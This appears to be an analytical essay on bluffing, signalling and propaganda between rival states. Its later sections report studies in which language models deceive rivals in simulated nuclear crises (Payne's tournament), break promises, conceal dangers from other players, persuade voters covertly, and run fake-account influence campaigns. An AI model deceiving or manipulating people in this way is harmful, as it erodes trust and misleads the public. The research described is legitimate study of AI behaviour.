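More bluffing can lead to more wars even when a government knows how often bluffers bluff and, by discounting each threat correctly, avoids being fooled on average. Suppose the government gives up the island whenever it thinks a fight is more likely than not, and that resolved rivals attack if it stands firm. If 30 per cent of bluffers make threats, the government gives way to all 540 threats. Bluffers gain 180 islands they would never have fought for, but war breaks out only in the 40 cases where a resolved rival gave no warning. If 80 per cent of bluffers make threats, the government gives way to nobody.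 Bluffers gain nothing, but all 400 resolved rivals go to war, ten times as many as before.

Bluffers might notice that their threats no longer work and bluff less. In this example the balance is a bluffing rate of 60 per cent, at which a threat is as likely to be genuine as not. Game theorists would expect bluffing to settle near that rate, but only if governments can tell what it is. A government may face a particular rival in only a few serious crises, and getting into a war could be how it learns that it has been too sceptical.

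Better detection can make threats informative again when bluffers become better at lying. If bluffers threaten 80 per cent of the time but the government's spies expose five in every eight bluffs, only 180 bluffs go undetected, and the chance of war after an unexposed threat is again 0.67. The effect of equal skill at lying therefore depends largely on how well governments detect lies.

### Proofs that cost something

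When rivals no longer believe each other's statements, a resolved state has to find a costly signal. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, also from 1997, Fearon distinguished two kinds. A state can sink costs by paying for something, such as a mobilisation, whether or not the crisis ends in war. Or its leader can tie his hands, for example by making a public vow that voters would punish him for breaking, so that he suffers only if he backs down.

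Suppose the island is worth 50 to a resolved state and 10 to one that would not fight. A mobilisation that costs 15 proves resolve, because a bluffer would spend more than the island is worth to it. If bluffers learn to stage an equally convincing mobilisation for 5, the resolved state needs one that would cost a bluffer more than 10, so skilled deception makes it more expensive for every state to prove its resolve.

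Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. If both leaders make public vows and then discover that neither was bluffing, neither can easily retreat. Leaders never bluff with either method in his model, though he acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do.

### Reputations for honesty

Words alone may still be credible between rivals who expect to deal with each other again. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that states often tell the truth because they want others to believe them next time. If a state is caught bluffing over a minor issue, others may not believe a genuine threat it makes over a major one. Sartori's leading case is from 1950, when the United States did not believe Chinese warnings against advancing into North Korea, partly because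 China had not carried out earlier threats over Taiwan. The warnings were genuine, and Chinese troops attacked.

Mearsheimer's *Why Leaders Lie* (2011) found that leaders seldom lie to one another and more often lie to their own people. He reasoned that governments trust each other so little on security that lies between them rarely succeed, and that constant lying would make diplomacy useless. This fits the idea that matched deceivers give up lying. But he counted only outright lies, and treated concealment and spin, which he thought more common, as separate kinds of deception. Historians are also less likely to discover a lie that worked.

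### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, spent the next few years boasting about missiles. In November 1959 he said that one factory had turned out 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. The Soviet Union actually had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States.

Many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. President Eisenhower was more sceptical, partly because American spy planes had photographed Soviet territory and found few missile sites, but he could not publish the evidence without exposing the secret flights. When the Soviet Union shot down one of the planes in May 1960, his government falsely claimed that it had been studying the weather. Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had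 captured the pilot.

American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. In June 1961 American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles, but by September the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead.

Khrushchev's boasts gained him little. In 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, and they were still there when the satellites revealed his weakness. That supports the view that rivals discount one another's claims. However, his claims helped to persuade Americans to build more missiles, which left him further behind. In 1962 he sent real missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for this weakness. Meanwhile, the United States had needed spy planes and satellites to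 learn what an honest rival could have told it. His lies therefore pushed both sides towards more expensive and riskier ways of proving or checking military strength, although a single case cannot show how often this happens.

### Payne's tournament

Historians can rarely compare what leaders announced with what they privately intended. Games between AI models make the comparison easier because the software can record both. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

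The models led two fictional powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced a signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. The software gave each option a score, such as 0 for returning to the starting positions, 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for limited nuclear use and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions.

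Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that chose the higher rung usually gained territory. A large enough lead ended the game. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally moving to a higher rung, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

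The table compares signals with actions. An action matches its signal if the two are within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Matched its signal | Went further | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The gap between Claude's signals and its actions depended on the stakes. Below 200 points, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 points and 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, and some of Claude's private reasoning supports him. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's short account of the tournament, quotes Claude as writing that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".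 The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because they group turns by how far Claude actually went, and even a player whose signals were merely imprecise would tend to exceed them on its most aggressive turns.

A false signal was also less able to deceive than it would be in a real crisis. According to the paper's appendix, a player saw its rival's signal only on the following turn, alongside the rival's action, so a lie could mislead the player only about what to expect later.

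One of GPT-5.2's games against Gemini shows how this could happen. On turn 18 GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini expected another bluff and forecast a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's pattern of "say-do" gaps. GPT-5.2 chose the campaign it had signalled, and an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war.

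### When the models played themselves

The tournament came closest to parity in deceptive skill when two copies of the same model played each other, although the states they led still had unequal forces.

| Match | How credible each side found the other | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v. Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 v. GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
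| Gemini v. Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Payne concludes from the game between two copies of Claude that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, because two sides that believe each other's threats may both escalate. But the copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. They expected restraint from each other, while the copies of Claude expected aggression. In these games, each side's belief about what its rival intended seems to matter more than how firmly it held that belief.

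One game per model is very little evidence, and the scenarios differed. Claude's copies played a rising power and a declining one, GPT-5.2's played through a test of alliances, and only Gemini's faced a deadline. The result of Claude's game also depended on the scoring rule. One copy was close to losing on turn 5, but on turn 7 it threatened to destroy its rival's cities while the rival made a lesser nuclear threat. The difference in escalation level was enough to win it the game.

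### Threats without concessions

Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear threats. They de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that begins with merely announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. For actions at 450 or above, the rate is 18 per cent in the paper's main text but 14 per cent (4 of 28) in an appendix. Payne's short account wrongly applies the 25 per cent to tactical nuclear use. Opponents de-escalated after a similar share of explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" (77 of 285), but GPT-5.2 made 241 of those threats. The paper does not report how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions, so these figures cannot show whether threats helped or made matters worse.

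Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times.

Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to concede. The rules may be a simpler explanation. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so there was no settlement both would prefer to fighting, and a player that chose a lower rung than its rival could expect to lose territory. The prompts also discouraged concessions. In the alliance scenario, the models were told that backing down would drive allies away, and in another, that defeat would end the nation's independence.

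### What the 95 per cent figure refers to

Accounts of the tournament often cite a figure of 95 per cent, but they differ on what it measures. King's College London's press release is headlined *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), while Payne, quoted on the same page, applies the figure to the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

At least one side used nuclear signalling in all 21 of the paper's games, and both sides did in 20. At least one side also reached rung 450 or above in 20 games. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, since neither copy went past 125. The paper labels everything from 450 up as "tactical use", but that range includes two rungs, 850 and 950, on which a state only threatens a strategic strike. So a model used a nuclear weapon against its rival in at most 20 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice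 because of accidents and once because Gemini chose it.

### How far the tournament can be trusted

Results were very different in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. It reached 450 or above in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In a contest for mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and used a nuclear weapon. That resembles the leaders in Goemans and Fey's model, who gamble because a moderate loss would be as bad for them as a total one. However, the deadline is not the only possible cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, and in the mineral contest the winner took everything.

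The unequal forces make the tournament a poor test of military parity, and 21 games are too few to separate the effects of the model, the scenario and the deadline. All three models have since been superseded. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. His simulations, which include a war over Taiwan in 2030, give the model military doctrine and historical cases. In these simulations, nuclear use tends to be limited, and stalemates and pauses are more common than decisive victories. But the material he supplies may push the model towards restraint, just as Payne's scoring may push models towards escalation.

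### Earlier and later crisis games

Two studies from 2024, now mainly of historical interest, found similar tendencies in older models. Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented nations in which most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices changed with details of the scenario.

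No replication of Payne's tournament seems to have appeared by December 2026, but two studies published in August tested models on related decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. When asked the same escalation question five times, models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. A single game may therefore be weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

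*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on one decision each, set on the last turn of a game. Their side had nuclear weapons, the other side could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English but never in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every language and scenario.

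The other two studies also tested GPT-5.2. It almost never used nuclear weapons in multiple-choice questions, rarely used them in Payne's open-ended games, and nearly always used them when it could win at no risk. The rules of a game seem to affect its choice at least as much as any settled disposition toward nuclear war, so no single setup supports a general prediction about AI and war.

### Games with several deceivers

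Other researchers have tested deception in games without weapons. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models broke public promises in 56.6 per cent of one-off games, usually without mentioning this in their reasoning. However, the researchers had assigned the promises, so the models had not chosen the commitments they broke. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models played a seven-player game of alliances and betrayal. Average rates of broken promises ranged from 35 to 51 per cent, but these included failures to act as well as direct betrayals.

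Repeated games are closer to a test of equally skilled deceivers. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five models play ten rounds of games such as the diner's dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally. Each player does better by ordering an expensive meal, but all would be better off if everyone ordered a cheap one. The models planned in private, announced what they would order and then placed their actual orders.

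When one Claude Opus 4.6 played with four copies of GPT-5.2, both models began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones about 90 per cent of the time. By the fourth round they had stopped lying and were announcing the expensive meals they ordered, and their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But they still did not cooperate. Each still earned 2 points a round, when they could all have earned 3 by ordering cheap meals.

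Equal skill did not always end deception. Five copies of GPT-5.2 acted against their announcements at least 90 per cent of the time in all ten rounds and earned the same 2 points. Unequal skill left the more trusting player worse off. A single Llama 4 Maverick, which tended to take announcements at face value, earned 0.82 points a round among four copies of GPT-5.2, which earned 2.37 each. Among four copies of Claude, it earned almost nothing. The gap was large mainly in this game, where one player's restraint directly benefits another.

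Announcements can be useful even among actors who deceive one another. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which language models manage industry, armies and natural resources. The models deceived one another even without permission to lie. Letting them declare future attacks lowered the risk of extinction but did not reduce conflict.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, shows the harm of disbelieving the truth most clearly. Four models chose among four rooms. Three held food, which was worth more to a player who did not have to share it, and any player who chose the fourth, a "death room", lost a point. One player knew which room was deadly, and the others did not know that anyone knew. The informed player deceived the others in 73 per cent of games, counting silence about the danger as deception.

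Honest warnings often failed. Players who openly doubted an honest warning entered the death room 44 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for players who did not openly doubt it. The doubt may not have caused all of that difference, but the pattern is what we would expect from the island example, since a true warning does little to help a player who expects lies.

Casey and colleagues then told all four players that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models they tested, and after honest warnings somebody entered the death room in only 1 of 229 games. Players could now ask who had the information, so it was harder to stay silent. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived the others in most games. The number of games with false statements rose from one before the change to 42 after it, and in 39 of those the informed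 player denied knowing anything.

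## Rival persuaders and the publics they address

Rival governments aim a great deal of propaganda at ordinary citizens, who cannot send spies or lie in return, as a government can when it suspects another of lying. Citizens might still benefit from the rivalry, because if two equally able persuaders want opposite things, each has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this protects an audience.

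### A prosecutor without an opponent

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed how much a persuader can achieve without lying. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Before hearing any evidence, she puts the chance of guilt at 30 per cent. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which tests to order, but must report the results honestly.

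Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts all 60.

She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions, but she has no better evidence. She decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted every defendant without hearing the case.

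### What an opponent adds

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, added a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal and can also order any investigation. If the prosecutor leaves 60 defendants under equal suspicion, the defence gains by ordering a test that clears the 30 innocent ones. If the judge leans towards acquittal but is unsure, the prosecutor gains by investigating further. One lawyer or the other gains from more investigation until the judge is certain, so the judge learns the truth in every case.

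This works because each lawyer can add evidence but cannot remove what the other has shown. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that an audience tends to learn more when there are more persuaders or their aims are more opposed. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested a similar model in a laboratory and found that two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one did alone.

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found that persuaders with directly opposed interests reveal everything in most cases, even if each has separate sources of evidence. But Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, point out that this result needs an audience whose best choice differs for every possible truth. A voter choosing between two parties has far too few choices to meet that condition.

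The audience's skill matters too. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) argues that a well-informed and suspicious decision-maker may not need competing persuaders, because she can assume that any evidence a party withholds is bad for that party. Competition is generally not enough for a naive or poorly informed audience unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Most citizens are poorly informed in this sense, since they do not know what evidence a foreign ministry could have published.

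### Several biased advisers

Collina and colleagues asked whether someone could get good advice from several AI systems if none of them fully shared her aims. Their example is a doctor who consults systems owned by different drug companies. Each system's aims are to help patients recover and to sell its owner's drugs. Because each drug has only one maker, averaging the systems' aims cancels out the commercial biases and leaves only the patients' recovery.

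Their theorem applies when some weighted mix of the advisers' aims is close to the user's own, and a perfectly loyal adviser could have told her the best choice. In any equilibrium, she then does almost as well as she would with the loyal adviser. If she did much worse, any adviser could switch to telling her the best choice. In equilibrium none of them would gain by switching, so the switch would not serve the weighted mix of their aims any better either. But that mix is nearly the same as her own aim, which the switch would serve much better, so she cannot be doing much worse.

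To see what the condition requires, suppose two great powers are courting a small country whose citizens want to stay neutral. Each power gives a score of 1 to an alliance with itself and 0 to an alliance with its rival. If both score neutrality at 0.8, the average is 0.8 for neutrality and 0.5 for each alliance, which matches the citizens' ranking. If both score neutrality at 0.2, it ranks last. Competition between the powers therefore helps these citizens only if each power cares more about keeping the country out of an alliance with its rival than about gaining the country as its own ally.

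The theorem also assumes that the user knows how each adviser will behave in any conversation and responds in the best possible way, but no public knows how foreign propagandists will behave.

### Why competition between states often fails

Two governments may be equally persuasive but speak to different audiences. Suppose each wants its citizens to support mobilisation, and each public starts with a 30 per cent belief that the other country is preparing to attack. If both governments use the prosecutor's method and neither country is preparing an attack, each public has a three-in-seven chance of a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, the chance that at least one public supports mobilisation is 33/49, or 67 per cent. Equal skill does not prevent these false alarms, because nobody contradicts either government at home. A free press helps only people who read more than one side, and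 many prefer outlets that share their views.

Citizens also cannot check much of the evidence. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Iraq denied it and was largely right, but few Americans had reason to believe Saddam Hussein's government.

Rival persuaders sometimes share an interest in withholding information. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine a terrorism trial in which the judge must decide whether interrogators used torture. The two lawyers disagree about the verdict, but neither wants terrorists to learn about interrogation methods, so the judge may learn less the more they care about secrecy. Similarly, in the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. Both governments knew and said nothing, partly because publicity might have created pressure to widen the war, so keeping the public ignorant may have helped to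 contain it.

The models also assume that an audience can absorb everything it hears. If there is one honest account of an event and one false one, a person who reads one at random finds the honest account half the time, but only one time in twenty if a propagandist adds 18 more false versions. A government can therefore confuse people without persuading them of any particular story. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russian officials and state media blamed first a Ukrainian fighter jet and then a Ukrainian missile. Investigators traced the missile to a Russian army brigade.

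Competing persuaders may not answer each other's claims. In 2020 a Chinese official suggested that the US Army had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. According to a 2024 Reuters investigation, the American military responded with a secret campaign that used at least 300 fake accounts to turn Filipinos against China's vaccine. Neither side's propaganda corrected the other's, and Filipinos faced two misleading claims.

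### How persuasive AI is

AI could change this contest by making persuasion cheaper, stronger or both. In one of the largest tests, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. More than a third of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month.

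Conversation moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with about 6 for a written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for conversation. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Models persuaded mainly by making large numbers of factual claims. In the most persuasive conditions, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

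Parity in AI persuasion seems fairly easy to reach. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only 1.6 points more persuasive. They also found that a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose its most persuasive reply from at least twelve. A state far behind in computing power could therefore come close to the leaders in persuasion. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

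In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI model changed voters' support for candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. A model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). About a third of the shift lasted for weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to be truthful. Equally skilled AI advocates may therefore differ in how reliable their arguments are.

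Persuading people to act seems to be a different task from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were no better than others at producing signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased action mainly among those who already did. A propagandist who wants an angry crowd may therefore do better to rouse hardliners than to convert moderates.

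### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a persuasive AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life, using a chatbot that the researchers built and 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others had a normal version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

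| Effect | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

The covert chatbot's effect on support for a monthly basic income was too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people assigned to the covert version never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. The rarity of these mentions does not fully explain the result, because people whose habits led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations did not change their views any more than others did. People assigned to the covert version were also less willing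 to keep using the chatbot.

A company could push harder, but it would be easier to catch. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to persuade.

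A rival can weaken a chatbot's influence by calling it biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, supports this. The chatbot in that experiment was arguing for the consensus among academic economists, so warnings about bias can make people resist sound arguments as well as manipulation.

### Covert campaigns and fake accounts

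Fake accounts can reach people who never discuss politics with a chatbot. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 false personas on Facebook and X for several political clients. The operator used Claude to write material and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. A government with few propagandists could buy such a service.

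Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that a website with ties to Russia published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it began using AI to write them, and that its articles stayed as persuasive as before. Reaching an audience is harder. OpenAI described five covert campaigns it had disrupted in 2024, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and found that none had gained a meaningful audience through its AI models. But AI companies can report only the campaigns they detect, so the successful ones may be missing.

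Older evidence also suggests that fake accounts mostly reach people who already agree with them. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinion or voting. But the petition experiments suggest that sympathisers are also the easiest people to persuade to act, an effect that a study of opinions could miss.

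The response to an influence campaign can also do damage. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported that coordinated TikTok accounts had promoted the winner, Călin Georgescu. Nobody has shown how many votes the accounts changed, and many Romanians felt the court had overruled them.

### How manipulated publics could affect peace

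Persuasion could reduce the room for compromise by turning voters against a deal. Suppose 55 per cent of voters support a peace treaty. If 30 per cent of them had a conversation as effective as the open one in the basic-income experiment, support would fall by about 6 points and the treaty would be rejected. If everyone received the covert treatment, support would fall to about 54 per cent. Both figures are probably too high for a treaty, because Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change. But small effects can decide a close vote. In October 2016 Colombians rejected a peace agreement with the FARC rebels by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent. A manager of the campaign against it later said the aim had been to make people vote angry, not to explain the agreement. The government renegotiated the deal and passed it through Congress, an option that a foreign partner might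 not have allowed.

Public anger can also push a government to escalate. In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador so that it read like an exchange of insults. He gave it to the press, crowds in Paris demanded war, and France declared it within a week. French ministers were already eager for a confrontation, so the telegram was only part of the cause.

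Mutual interference also creates a risk that a government will blame its rival for genuine opposition. In 2011, Vladimir Putin accused Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, of inciting protests in Russia. American intelligence agencies later concluded that this grievance was one reason for Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Equal ability to interfere might deter both sides if each could identify the culprit, but fake accounts are designed to hide who runs them.

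Forgeries can make agreements between rivals look dangerous. Four days before the British election of October 1924, the *Daily Mail* printed a letter, almost certainly forged, in which a Soviet official urged British communists to prepare for revolution. The Labour government, which had negotiated two treaties with the Soviet Union, lost the election, and the next government dropped the treaties. The letter probably did not decide the result, since Labour's vote rose, but it made the treaties harder to defend.

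The same tools could calm a public. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A government that wanted peace could use such conversations to rebut a forged letter, if its citizens trusted it enough to take part.

### Open and closed societies

Equal tools can have unequal effects because persuaders need access to an audience. Suppose two rival states have equally good chatbots, each of which shifts the average user's opinion by 10 points. If one state's chatbot reaches 20 per cent of its rival's citizens, but censorship limits the rival's chatbot to 1 per cent, the first shifts public opinion by 2 points and the second by only 0.1. China, for example, blocks most large American social networks, while Chinese propagandists can open accounts on them.

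Censorship may leave a public less prepared for the information that gets through. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone had little effect, because few sought out foreign news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged students to read it, many continued afterwards, and their beliefs about politics and the economy changed substantially and lastingly. A foreign power that could attract attention inside a closed society might therefore gain more from each person it reached than it would in an open one.

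Citizens of closed societies are also more exposed to persuasion by their own rulers, who argue their case without an opponent. In an open society, journalists and opposition parties can challenge the government's case for war, but also its case for compromise. A government that controls the media is freer to argue for either. China allowed angry protests after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them in 2001, when a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane. That made it easier for Beijing to accept a carefully worded American letter of regret and release the crew.

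## Nuclear deterrence and whether AI weakens it

Governments that misjudge each other can blunder into a war that neither wanted. If both have nuclear weapons, such a war could destroy them both. That prospect restrains even a state with far more weapons than its rival, but only while it believes the rival could retaliate.

### Why surviving weapons matter more than equal numbers

In the late 1950s many Western commentators thought that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads on missiles, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He put the chance that one of those bombers would survive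 the Soviet attack at about one in a million, even if each had its own base and a very strong shelter. He argued that matching a rival's weapons does not deter it, because deterrence requires the ability to strike back after being hit.

Suppose two states have 400 warheads each. If 25 per cent of one state's warheads would survive a surprise attack, it could retaliate with 100. If only 2 per cent would survive, it could retaliate with 8. The arsenals are equal in both cases, but an attacker might be willing to risk retaliation with 8 warheads but not with 100.

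Survival is one of six hurdles Wohlstetter lists for a retaliatory force. The force must also be safe and affordable in peacetime, receive the order to launch, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defences, and destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated its cities. If 80 per cent of the warheads that reach each of the last four hurdles clear it, the 100 surviving warheads fall to about 41 and the 8 to about 3.

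Wohlstetter feared that at times in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack. The Soviet missile force grew more slowly than many American analysts had expected, and by the end of the decade both superpowers had missiles in submarines and hardened silos.

### The fear of a surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) explains why equal forces are dangerous if neither would survive a first strike. He imagines a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

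In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each state, a successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and a war that both start at once is worth 0. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −h, h |
| **A attacks** | h, −h | 0, 0 |

If h is less than 1, both do best when neither attacks. But if A thinks B has a probability P of attacking anyway, through error or panic, then waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph to A, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Waiting is better only if P is less than 1 − h.

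The value of h depends on how vulnerable the weapons are. Suppose A puts the chance of an attack by B at 20 per cent. If many of B's weapons would survive a first strike and h is only 0.5, waiting is worth 0.7 to A and attacking is worth 0.4. If hardly any would survive and h is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.62 and attacking is worth 0.72, so A strikes first. B has the same forces and can work out what A will do, so it also wants to strike first. If h were 0.99, A would strike first even if it put the chance of an attack by B at just over 1 per cent.

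Schelling found that each side's worry about the other's worries does not make this fear snowball if both sides calculate carefully and know the underlying risk of an irrational attack. Either that risk is already large enough to make one of them strike, or neither does. But fear can snowball when governments rely on imperfect warning systems. A frightened government may order its forces to respond to weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its rival then has a reason to respond to weaker evidence too.

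Schelling also showed that large arsenals can be safer than small ones. Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile, and an attacker wants to leave its victim with fewer than 100. The attacker needs just over 200 missiles if the victim has 200, but over 800 if the victim has 400, and over 2,400 if the victim has 800. This argument was weaker by the mid-1970s, when both superpowers had missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. With three warheads apiece, 800 missiles could deliver the 2,400 warheads needed against 800 others, so equal numbers would no longer protect either side.

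### Nuclear safety and smaller wars

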